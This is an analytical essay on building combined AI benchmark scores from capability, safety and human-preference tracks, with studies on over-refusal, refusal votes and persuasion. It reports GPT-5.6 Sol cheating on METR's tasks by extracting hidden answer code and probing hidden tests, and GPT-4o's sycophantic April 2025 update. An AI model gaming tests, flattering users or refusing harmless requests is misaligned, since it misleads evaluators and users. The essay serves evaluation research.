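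The reply is convincing for a particular user, who may even have a real common unit, such as money. Suppose an office gives its assistant 10,000 tasks a month, each mistake costs $2 to fix, and the assistant faces 50 attacks a month. Mistakes then cost $2,000 a month with P, $4,000 with Q and $6,000 with R, and the expected numbers of successful attacks are 10, 4 and 1. P is cheapest if a successful attack costs less than $333, Q if it costs between $333 and $667, and R if it costs more than $667. S is never cheapest, and adding it doesn't change these thresholds.

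The reply doesn't justify using a single exchange rate for everyone. One choice shows only an upper or lower limit on the chooser's rate. The rate can also change along the scale, since a rise in attack success from 2% to 8% may matter more to a firm than a rise from 20% to 26%. Another office with more attacks or more serious mistakes would have different thresholds. If a successful attack could help someone make a biological weapon, nobody can reliably put a value on that harm, so a guess would determine the result. Some people also won't go below a certain level of safety whatever they gain in return, and no fixed rate can express that.

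Fonseca Rivera and colleagues take a similar position on safety scores, where any combined score depends on how evaluators weigh harmful answers against needless refusals. They ask evaluators to justify their weights and to report distinct abilities separately. The objection therefore rules out a neutral combined score but still allows one made for a stated purpose. Organisers who don't know their readers' purposes can publish the thresholds instead. For P, Q and R, leaving votes aside, these are 0.6 and 1.2 points of attack success per point of accuracy. Min–max scaling set the rate at 0.9 before S joined and 3.9 afterwards, without anyone choosing either value.

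## Whether safety and preference scores measure something other than capability

The exchange rates for P, Q and R treat accuracy, attack success and votes as three separate qualities. In the invented figures, though, the models rank in the same order by votes as by accuracy, and in the reverse order by resistance to attack. Three models are too few to show that the scores are related, since two unrelated tests would rank three models in the same order one time in six. But if real votes followed accuracy that closely over many models, adding them to a composite score would mostly count accuracy a second time.

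### The double-counting argument

The worry runs as follows:

1. A composite score should count each quality once, or as often as the organisers have decided.
2. Some safety scores and some preference scores mostly track capability.
3. So a composite with three tracks may count capability up to three times.

Few people would dispute that organisers who want capability to make up two thirds of the score should choose that openly. If they instead count capability more than once by accident, a developer can raise its "safety" score by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

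The second premise is a claim about data, and researchers have tested it several times.

### A capability score built from twelve benchmarks

Ren and colleagues first needed one number for each model's capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and converted each benchmark to z-scores. They then used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few weighted sums. The first principal component is the weighted sum on which the models differ most:

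$$\text{capability score of model } i = w_1 z_{i1} + w_2 z_{i2} + \dots + w_{12} z_{i12}$$

Here $z_{i1}$ is the model's z-score on the first benchmark, and the squares of the weights *w* add up to 1. With two benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7 between them, both would get the same weight, and the component would capture (1 + 0.7)/2, or 85%, of the variation in the scores. With the study's twelve benchmarks, it captured 70.8%. The capability scores in the study range from at least 4.85 (Mixtral 8x22B) down to −7.56 (a very small Qwen model).

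Ren and colleagues then compared this ranking with the ranking on each safety or preference test, with every test scored so that higher means safer. A rank correlation of 100% means that the two orders are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. They count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average.

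| Test | What earns a high score | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral wrongs | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversations that LLM judges rate highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | People's votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the attack | −31.4% |
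| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

The table supports the second premise for some tests and refutes it for others. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what people consider wrong, and more capable models score higher. Resisting a jailbreak depends on how a model uses its knowledge, and the more capable models in this group were, if anything, slightly worse at it. WMDP is a knowledge test on which lower scores count as safer, so including it in the safety track penalises capability.

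Chatbot Arena's 62.1% correlation with the combined capability score is weaker evidence that votes just measure capability than Ren and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare it with the 67.5% correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, but the twelve benchmarks correlate with the combined score at roughly 84% (the square root of 0.708), partly because the score includes them. The 62.1% correlation leaves about 61% of the variation in the vote ranking that the capability score doesn't explain. MT-Bench scores correlate more strongly with capability, but they come from LLM judges.

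How much a score reflects capability can depend on its formula as well as the behaviour it describes. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure of this, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model always says 90% and is right 90% of the time, and another always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because the formula also rewards being right more often. In the study, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 20.1%.

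We can use these figures to estimate how much a composite score double-counts capability. Suppose the composite is the average of three standardised scores, and one model is a standard deviation more capable than another. If capability affected only its own track, the more capable model's composite would be 0.33 higher. Each of the other two tracks adds, on average, a third of its correlation with capability, if we treat the rank correlations as Pearson correlations.

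| Safety track, with Chatbot Arena as the preference track | Expected rise in the composite | Times that capability counts |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | (1 + 0.62 + 0.82)/3 = 0.81 | 2.4 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | (1 + 0.62 − 0.31)/3 = 0.44 | 1.3 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | (1 + 0.62 − 0.88)/3 = 0.25 | 0.7 |

So "up to three times" is close to the truth for one safety test but quite wrong for another. The models are also old, and Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations again as training methods change.

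### Nine models and then twenty

The correlation between safety and capability scores can be very different on a newer set of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. The researchers compared the results with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a rank correlation with MMLU of 0.85 on the first nine models and 0.16 on twenty.

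With only nine models, this would have looked like a test of capability. Small groups of models can produce strong correlations by chance, whether positive or negative. Across seven models, clearing harmless records on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on another benchmark, AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off. Across eighteen models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the eighteen, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Most campaigns test fewer than eighteen models, so they can't settle from their own results whether safety and preference scores count capability twice.

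The choice of score matters here too. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. F1 still correlated with MMLU at 0.76 on the twenty models. A program that always answers "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time, because 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

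AgentHarm gives an agent harmful multi-step tasks and scores how much of each task it completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The safest of the eighteen models by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored 30.4% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Its AgentHarm score doesn't show how much of its safety came from refusing and how much from incompetence.

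### How many qualities "safety" contains

A safety score could differ from capability and still be a poor single track, if it mixed several unrelated qualities. Factor analysis is the usual tool for finding out. It assumes that each test score is the sum of a part that it shares with other tests and a part of its own:

$$z_j = \lambda_j F + u_j$$

*F* is the shared factor, the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test *j* depends on it, and $u_j$ is everything specific to that test, including chance. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When one factor can't reproduce the correlations between the tests, the researcher adds another. Factor analysis is better than principal component analysis for studying what tests have in common, because it separates the shared part from the rest.

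One factor explains much of the variation in capability scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed twelve capability benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, using 96 model configurations with scores on all of them. Even when Zhu fitted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as office tasks and customer service, but they did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

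A campaign that reports a single capability score loses some detail but preserves most of the differences between models. Zhu hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small gain disappeared with one family of prediction methods.

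On safety, by contrast, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three abilities behind eight benchmarks. Two of them, refusal strictness and truthfulness, were almost unrelated across 134 models, with a correlation of 0.01. The researchers caution that their data don't clearly show whether there are two abilities or three, and one version of their test for the number of factors favours two, but in either case a single ability doesn't explain the scores.

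Their results also show a kind of double-counting unrelated to capability. Three of the eight benchmarks reward strict refusal, and one, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards answering harmless requests. Suppose a model becomes stricter, gaining 10 points on each of the three and losing 25 on OR-Bench-Hard. Its safety score, the average over the eight benchmarks, rises by (30 − 25)/8, or about 0.6 points, even though it now refuses many more harmless requests.

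Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used a wider sample, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks under labels such as "reasoning", "refusal" and "bias". After excluding eight benchmarks whose scores varied too little or that had formatting problems, they checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models alike. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often did not. Under the labels "refusal", "safety detection" and "bias", many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

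They checked this with the individual answers, using item response theory. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers once from a single ability shared by both benchmarks and once from a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved the prediction by 0.012 for pairs of capability tests with the same label and by 0.032 for pairs of safety tests with the same label. The largest gain, 0.062, was for a refusal test paired with an over-refusal test.

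Some safety tests are better classed as capability tests. In one kind of item from BBQ, a test of social bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on the reasoning tests than with scores on the other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that a BBQ score is often the only bias result in a commercial model release.

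Safety tests can be useful even when their results agree only weakly. Doctors score a newborn's health by adding up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and breathing, which need not rise and fall together. The sum is useful because doctors have decided that all five signs matter. Organisers can build a safety score in the same way, but its meaning then comes from the tests they chose, so the score isn't evidence of a single underlying quality called safety.

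A single capability track is therefore much easier to defend than a single safety track. Separate results make more sense for compliance with harmful requests, over-refusal, truthfulness and conduct when acting alone. When the organisers check for double counting, dangerous-capability tests belong with the capability benchmarks, whatever heading the report puts them under.

### One refusal, three scores

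Sometimes the tracks are linked because their scoring rules treat the same response differently. Suppose a model declines to explain how a certain toxin blocks nerve signals. The refusal is a pass if the question is in a set of harmful requests, but a wrong answer if it is in a biology benchmark. If a visitor to a voting site asked the question, the visitor will probably vote for the other model.

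A change in caution can therefore look like a change in capability. Suppose a model gets 80% of a biology benchmark right and 20% of attacks on it succeed. Its developer then adds a filter that blocks a random tenth of all biology requests, including attacks. Accuracy falls to 72% and attack success to 18%. Across many models with filters of varying strength, safety and capability would appear to be opposed, even though the models' knowledge of biology had not changed. OpenAI reported two scores for Astra's laboratory knowledge, 63.33% and 90.00%, which differ for the same reason.

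### Separating caution from discernment

Testers can check whether a model refuses the right things by giving it two requests on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark uses this method. Experts wrote its harmful prompts, which concern weapons, political violence and crime, and each has a harmless counterpart. If the harmful prompt asks for a plan to repeat a crime, the harmless one might ask for a historical account of it.

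Each harmful prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the model's answer contains information someone could use to do harm. Three LLM judges answer each question, and the majority decides. The risk score is the average share of "yes" verdicts, and the over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts the model refuses. Lower scores are better on both.

The last column below, which is not part of the benchmark, subtracts both scores from 100, so a program that refuses everything or complies fully with everything gets zero.

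| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | 100 − risk − over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 | 65.97 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 | 76.57 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24 | 76.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 | 56.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 | 25.12 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk of the 26 models for which Scale AI lists both scores, but this is partly because it is cautious, and it also refused about one harmless request in five. It ranks ninth in the last column. o3 is nearly as safe and refuses about a third as many harmless requests, so it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. DeepSeek R1 refuses almost nothing. Claude 3.5 Haiku has higher risk and more over-refusal than o3. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the lowest risk score on the leaderboard has since fallen to 8.24.

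The last column treats a point of risk and a point of over-refusal as equally bad, which is another weighting that a reader may reject. A campaign should publish the two scores separately.

The scores in this design can also still depend on capability. A model that answers every prompt with nonsense gives criminals no useful help and refuses nobody, so it would score 0 on risk, 0 on over-refusal and a perfect 100 in the last column. Testers therefore need to grade the quality of the answers to the harmless prompts, as well as whether the model answered. A model that explains the history of a crime well but won't help to repeat it has shown that it can tell harmless requests from harmful ones. If its account of the history is useless too, it may have a low risk score only because it doesn't know enough to help.

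### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A judgement about conduct can also determine a capability score. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its trial submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

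METR had to decide how to score these attempts. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the three results:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's normal rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's normal rule. If cheating counts as success, Sol is far ahead of both. Discarding the cheating attempts removed some of the most informative tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

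Counting cheating as failure measures the length of task that Sol completes in the way its user asked. This underestimates Sol's ability if it could have solved a task honestly but took a shortcut because one was available. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with building software when it actually found the answer key. Breaking a test is a skill that a security officer should care about, but it is different from the skill the test was designed to measure.

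In a joint campaign, the normal rule can also make the composite penalise one act twice, if the safety track records Sol's cheating as misconduct and the capability track records it as failure. A clearer report would give the horizon under each rule alongside the cheating rate. That rate needs careful interpretation, because METR believes the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

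The trouble continued after Sol. METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November, and its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Why a correlation doesn't settle it

The double-counting argument has one premise about qualities and another about scores that rise and fall together. To connect them, it must assume that such scores measure the same quality, which is often false. Among schoolchildren, for example, height rises with vocabulary because both increase with age, but measuring height does not test vocabulary.

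Release date can make models' scores correlate, as age can for children's scores. Newer models are more capable, and their developers have also had more time to work on safety. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main capability factor ($R^2$ = 0.505), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. If a safety score followed release date just as closely and had no other connection with capability, it would still correlate with capability at about 0.5 (0.71 × 0.71), which is above the 40% that Ren and colleagues count as low. A composite that included both scores would not be counting the same property twice, despite this correlation.

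A weak correlation is just as ambiguous, because random variation in scores lowers correlations towards zero. If chance accounts for half of the variation in one test and a fifth in another, the two will correlate at only $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8}$, or 0.63, even if they measure the same quality. So Chatbot Arena's 62.1% could come from either a noisy test of capability or a precise test of something else that capable models tend to have.

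Better evidence comes from changing one thing at a time. OpenAI's confirmation policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol from 18.8% to 8.0% without any change to the model's training, so that test responds to something other than capability. Testers can also give a model a bigger token budget while leaving its training and safeguards unchanged. If its score on a "safety" test rises as much as its score on a mathematics benchmark, the safety test probably measures problem-solving. But extra reasoning may also help the model notice that a request is harmful, so testers would have to read some of the answers to find out which explanation is right.

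Another approach is to compare models of similar capability, as Wang and colleagues did with an enlarged set of up to 41 models. After they adjusted for MMLU and GPQA scores, a model's developer still accounted for about 57% of the differences in resistance to jailbreaks and 34% of the differences in avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. This suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, though the percentages are rough because they come from only a few models per developer.

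Psychologists have had a stricter standard since 1959, when Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a test should agree with tests that measure the same quality by a different method (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). Many AI benchmarks do badly by this standard. When Desai and colleagues separated tests that use an LLM judge from all the others, sharing that format strongly predicted agreement between two tests, while sharing a label no longer predicted it at all. If a campaign uses LLM judges for both its safety and preference tracks, the two may agree simply because of how the judges grade.

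The most useful evidence would be a safety score that predicts later harm better than capability does. None of these studies had data on real harm, but Wang and colleagues used a separate jailbreak test as a stand-in. Capability barely correlated with the results of that test on the original models (0.08). AgentHarm scores correlated with them at 0.72 after adjustment for capability, although the plausible range runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so this supports AgentHarm as a test of compliance. It is little evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general, because with the same adjustment its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

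## What human judges add, and when they disagree with the safety tests

Chatbot Arena's voters rank models partly on capability, but they also react to things that capability benchmarks don't score, such as tone, length and refusals. Whether these reactions are useful to a campaign depends on whom the organisers ask and what they ask them.

### Four questions for a human judge

Organisers can ask people which of two answers they prefer, how good an answer is, whether it broke a rule, or whether it helped them do a task. Suppose a parent asks three chatbots how much of a medicine to give a toddler. The first gives a warm, detailed answer with the wrong dose. The second gives the right dose in one line. The third tells the parent to ask a pharmacist. Many parents would prefer the first answer, and a paediatrician would probably rate the second highest. If the rule is that a chatbot must not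 give doses for children, only the third passes. If the test is whether the toddler gets the right dose, the second passes, and so does the third if the parent asks a pharmacist.

A vote is the hardest of these to interpret because it mixes what people notice with how much they care about it, so two people can see the same differences between two answers and vote in opposite ways. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had seven people compare pairs of answers in 23 cases. Two raters agreed 92.3% of the time when asked about a single attribute, but 62.1% of the time when asked which answer was better overall. Coin tosses would agree about 50% of the time. The study is tiny, and the researchers picked most of the cases because LLM judges had disagreed about them, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary answers.

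It also matters who the judges are. Anonymous voters are cheap and ask their own questions, but nobody knows whom they represent. A paid sample can match a population, though its members may have little stake in the answers. Trained annotators are the best choice for applying a written rule, though even they could not always decide in the ARIA pilot. Domain experts catch errors that the others miss, but they are expensive and may prefer different answers from the public. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, compares two of these groups directly. Its *Leaderboards* page describes a health evaluation in which the public judges models' advice and practising clinicians check the same models' advice.

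### A representative sample

Prolific also runs HUMAINE, which ranks models by the preferences of a sample whose demographic makeup is known. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results for 28 models and 23,404 people in the US and the UK. (Prolific's leaderboard page gives 27 models and more than 20,000 people.) The participants fall into 22 overlapping groups: six by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by politics, with separate groups for each country.

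A participant picks a topic and sends each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, the participant chooses a winner or a tie on each of four qualities and then overall. The qualities are task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation adapts, and "Trust, Ethics & Safety".

The statistical model extends Bradley–Terry in two ways. It gives each AI model an overall skill plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and it treats a tie as an outcome of its own. If *η* is model A's advantage over model B with a particular rater, then

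$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

Here *ν* represents how readily people call a tie on that question. If *η* is 0.5 and *ν* is 0.2, A wins 67% of comparisons, ties 8% and loses 25%. If *ν* is 4 instead, A wins 26%, ties 64% and loses 10%. A wins about 2.7 times as often as it loses in both cases, so a question that mostly produces ties can still rank the models, but it needs roughly two and a half times as many votes to produce the same number of non-tied results.

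The last step adjusts the results using census data. Suppose 60% of people under 35 and 40% of everyone else prefer a model. If half the panel is under 35, the unadjusted figure is 50%. If only 30% of the population is under 35, the adjusted figure is 46%.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, though it ranked only 13th on HELM at the time. Demographic groups disagreed about the models below the leaders. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth.

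Some of this movement is noise, because many models in the lower half of the table have nearly the same score and swap places easily. But all the groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, so noise should affect the rankings by politics and ethnicity about as much as those by age, and the larger shift with age is probably real. Smaller samples can leave few votes for each pair of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses HUMAINE votes on 15 models by ethnic group, and the smallest group cast 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each of the 105 possible pairs.

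HUMAINE doesn't work well as a safety test. Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, but the conversations gave people little chance to judge this, since the most common subjects were health, sport, technology and cooking. Petrova and colleagues conclude that judging safety needs more specialised situations. Prolific has a separate alignment leaderboard for this, which uses 904 scenarios that put models under pressure.

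### Open voting and the control for style

Arena lets anyone vote and doesn't adjust the votes to match a census. Most of its conversations are short. In one published set of 57,477 comparisons, about 86% consisted of a single prompt, whereas HUMAINE conversations had a median of six turns. But Arena's voters bring their own problems to solve, while only 2.4% of HUMAINE conversations were requests for technical help. A firm choosing a coding assistant may learn more from Arena, and a public broadcaster choosing a chatbot for its audience would do better with HUMAINE.

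Voters also tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. Arena introduced a correction for this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024). The idea is to add the difference in style, *s*, to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the fit can attribute some wins to style and the rest to the models. In log odds:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = R_A - R_B + \beta s$$

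Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which is a log odds of 0.41. If A's answers are typically one unit longer and each extra unit adds 0.25 to A's log odds, the log odds at equal length would be 0.16, so A should win about 54% of votes.

When Arena applied the control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up to tie for first. The control can overcorrect, because some questions need long answers. Organisers should therefore publish ratings with and without the control.

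### How voters treat refusals

Refusals lose a model far more votes than plain formatting does. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Pasch studied 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from Arena. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. An ethical refusal cites harm, law or morals, and a technical refusal cites a limitation such as a lack of live data. In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch used two LLMs to judge the same comparisons.

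| Kind of answer | People: won | People: lost | People: tied | GPT-4o as judge: won | Llama 3 70B as judge: won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 27% | 24% |

Voters preferred an ethical refusal to a normal answer only 4% of the time. When OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt as potentially harmful, refusals won 11% of contests and still lost 43%.

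The effect on a rating depends on how often a model refuses. If a tie counts as half a win, a normal answer earns about 0.52 of a win and an ethical refusal about 0.29. A model that refuses 6% more of its prompts than an otherwise equal rival would then rate about 10 points lower. P leads Q by that much in the invented example, so the whole gap could come from Q refusing more often, with its other answers as good as P's.

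These figures don't prove that the refusals caused the losses, because prompts that models refuse differ from other prompts. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tests causation more directly by using the randomness in models' answers. The same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts, so he could compare how often users sent another message after each. He had enough data to do this for 13 pairings of a model with a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who carried on by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4. In the other six, he found no clear effect.

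Users who continue aren't necessarily satisfied, though. In one pairing, refusals seemed to increase the share of users who continued, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the refused request.

The wording of a refusal also affects how people react to it. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of ways to refuse, found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. A developer can respond to the first finding by explaining refusals better, without making the model less safe. If it responds to the second by having the model give people part of what they asked for, the model's preference score may rise while its safety score falls.

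The problem remains even when people are asked directly about ethics. When participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* rated whether a response was ethically appropriate, the model's way of responding accounted for about 22% of the variation in their ratings. Whether the user meant harm accounted for only 0.04%, although a safety tester would expect intent to matter a great deal.

### What to do with votes on harmful requests

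Suppose models X and Y are equally good on ordinary prompts, but X refuses every harmful request and Y answers them all. Of 1,000 votes with no ties, 50 concern harmful requests. X wins 5 of those and half of the other 950, which gives it 480 votes, or 48%, and a rating 14 points below Y's. A composite score would reward X's refusals in the safety track and penalise them in the preference track.

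These votes are poor evidence that the model should have given the harmful answer, because the voter is the person who wanted it. They do record how people really reacted, which is the argument for keeping them.

Organisers could instead remove every conversation that contains a refusal, but this would also hide needless refusals. In Pasch's data, 70% of ethical refusals were replies to prompts that the moderation filter had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. If X also refuses 50 of the 950 ordinary prompts, and wins 5 of those votes and half of the other 900, it wins only 455 of the 950. Removing the 50 conversations would wrongly put X level with Y, because voters were right to penalise those refusals.

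The organisers therefore need to separate harmless prompts from harmful ones before anyone votes, regardless of how the models answered. The main preference rating can then use only the harmless prompts. Votes on harmful requests get a separate score, and the safety track determines whether the model should have refused. For these requests, people can still compare two refusals, which shows which wording they find less insulting without rewarding a model for complying. An automatic filter cannot do all the sorting because it may miss dangerous prompts, so trained annotators need to check the doubtful ones.

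Replacing the voters with LLM judges would introduce a different bias. Ethical refusals won far more often with GPT-4o as the judge than with people, partly because GPT-4o called fewer ties. After adjusting for features such as length, Pasch still found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points with people and by 12 with GPT-4o. Technical refusals lowered it by about the same amount with both. A campaign that uses LLM judges for preference may therefore make a cautious model look more popular than it is.

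### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Preference can also conflict with safety when a model refuses nothing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

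OpenAI's offline tests, which run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good before the launch. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about flattery. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called the decision wrong.

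Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts. A/B tests are also human evidence, so one group of people outweighed another. The larger group, the users in the A/B tests, showed whether they liked the model, while the experts came closer to judging whether it behaved as it should.

The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The update had added these ratings as a reward, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. If training teaches a model to win approval by agreeing with people, its score will rise on a test that measures approval.

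The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. A company that blocked every release because a few testers felt uneasy would release very little. But the testers' unease could have led to a quick check. OpenAI could have written 200 prompts in which a user proposes something unwise or says something false, and had annotators record how often each version of the model went along with it. This would have tested whether the model followed OpenAI's existing published guidelines, which discourage sycophancy, rather than whether people liked its responses.

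Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users opt in to an early "alpha" version. OpenAI had already announced changes to training and system prompts in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode. Its system card for GPT-5, published that August, included sycophancy results. The alpha version is the least convincing of these remedies. Having more users test the model will help catch flattery only if OpenAI asks them to describe what the model did, since people who enjoy flattery will give it another thumbs-up.

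### Whether users should have the last word

Someone could object that second-guessing users' votes is paternalistic. On this view, a chatbot exists for its users and they know best whether it serves them, so their votes should decide when votes and safety tests conflict.

The objection has some merit. Developers have their own reasons to make models refuse requests, such as avoiding bad publicity, and a developer that writes its own safety tests may build the same caution into them. Users' votes are one of the few outside checks on this caution, and users are the right people to judge that a model has failed when it won't tell a harmless joke.

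Users may know which answer serves them, but that gives them no authority over harm to other people. A man who asks how to track his former partner's phone may be delighted with the answer, but she doesn't get to rate it. A representative sample of judges would at least include people in her position, but the organisers would have to ask them what a chatbot should do with such a request, instead of asking which answer they enjoyed.

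User preferences are also a poor guide when users can't see the mistake. The parent who votes for the warm answer doesn't know that the dose in it is wrong. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people were more satisfied with made-up answers (hallucinations) than with refusals. Explaining an occasional refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91, but average satisfaction across all answers was still slightly lower than among people whose assistant never refused. A preference track can therefore penalise a model for refusing a question it can't answer correctly.

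Users may also be judging a system that is very good at changing their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than expert humans did, including world championship debaters, and raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The experiments didn't test whether a model can persuade people to rate it highly, so applying the results to votes is an inference. But the AI's advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly, and coached experts could match it when it had to write at human speed and length. Arena's voters also favour longer answers, so their votes may partly reflect the same effect.

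Controlling for length would reduce that effect, but it wouldn't show whether the information is true. To check that, the organisers can give experts a random sample of the answers that users preferred. If the experts find a serious error in 20 of 200 such answers, the error rate is 10%, give or take about 4 points, and it belongs next to the model's rating.

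## Weights: what they say, what they do and who sets them

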